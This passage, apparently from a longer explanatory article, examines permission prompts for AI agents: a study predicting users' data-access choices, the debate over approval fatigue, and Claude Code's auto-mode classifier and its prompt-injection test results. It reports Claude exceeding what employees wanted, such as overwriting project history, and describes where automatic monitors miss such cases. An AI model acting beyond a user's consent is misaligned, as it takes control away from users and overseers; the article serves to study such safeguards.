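Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer permission requests for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, which data an imagined assistant could share with which tools. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that occasion only.

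Their predictor gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and the choices of people with similar histories. It matched 85.1% of decisions overall, and 94.4% when it answered only the quarter of requests where it was most confident. It matched 66.9% with no history for the person and 77.7% with history from one to four earlier requests.

Participants allowed the request in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor was slightly less accurate than that when it had no history for a person and much more accurate when it had a full history, but even then it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

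The test also left out every answer where someone wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Those are probably the hardest cases to predict, and Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their rules. Accuracy varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth.

A permission choice can be unsafe even when a system predicts it accurately. When participants in the same study wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such decisions would repeat the mistake without giving anyone a chance to notice it.

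### A last check or a habit of agreeing

Supporters of approvals see them as a necessary last check, especially before rare, irreversible actions. The strongest evidence comes from the failures of automatic reviewers. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and could settle the question in a few seconds if asked.

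Critics reply that frequent prompts train people to agree. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers supports this claim, as do the blanket rules that users write to avoid the prompts. In Yan's study, however, the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most unwanted actions. But 18 prompts in about ten minutes may be too few for a habit to form.

Both positions can be right, because the first concerns a few serious decisions and the second a constant stream of small ones. None of these studies tested an arrangement that would suit both, in which people with something to lose see only occasional prompts, each about an irreversible action. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgment over larger decisions, though users may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous.

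Fixed rules can spare users many small decisions. Claude Code's auto mode allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. A classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so text injected into a web page doesn't reach it directly. On 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

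The classifier's value against prompt injection is harder to judge. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the permission checks off, so the classifier had little left to stop. In the same test, automatic review had a clearer effect for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

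Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of a prompt they must answer. Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations and prompt a person only when its records are incomplete, showing what is missing.
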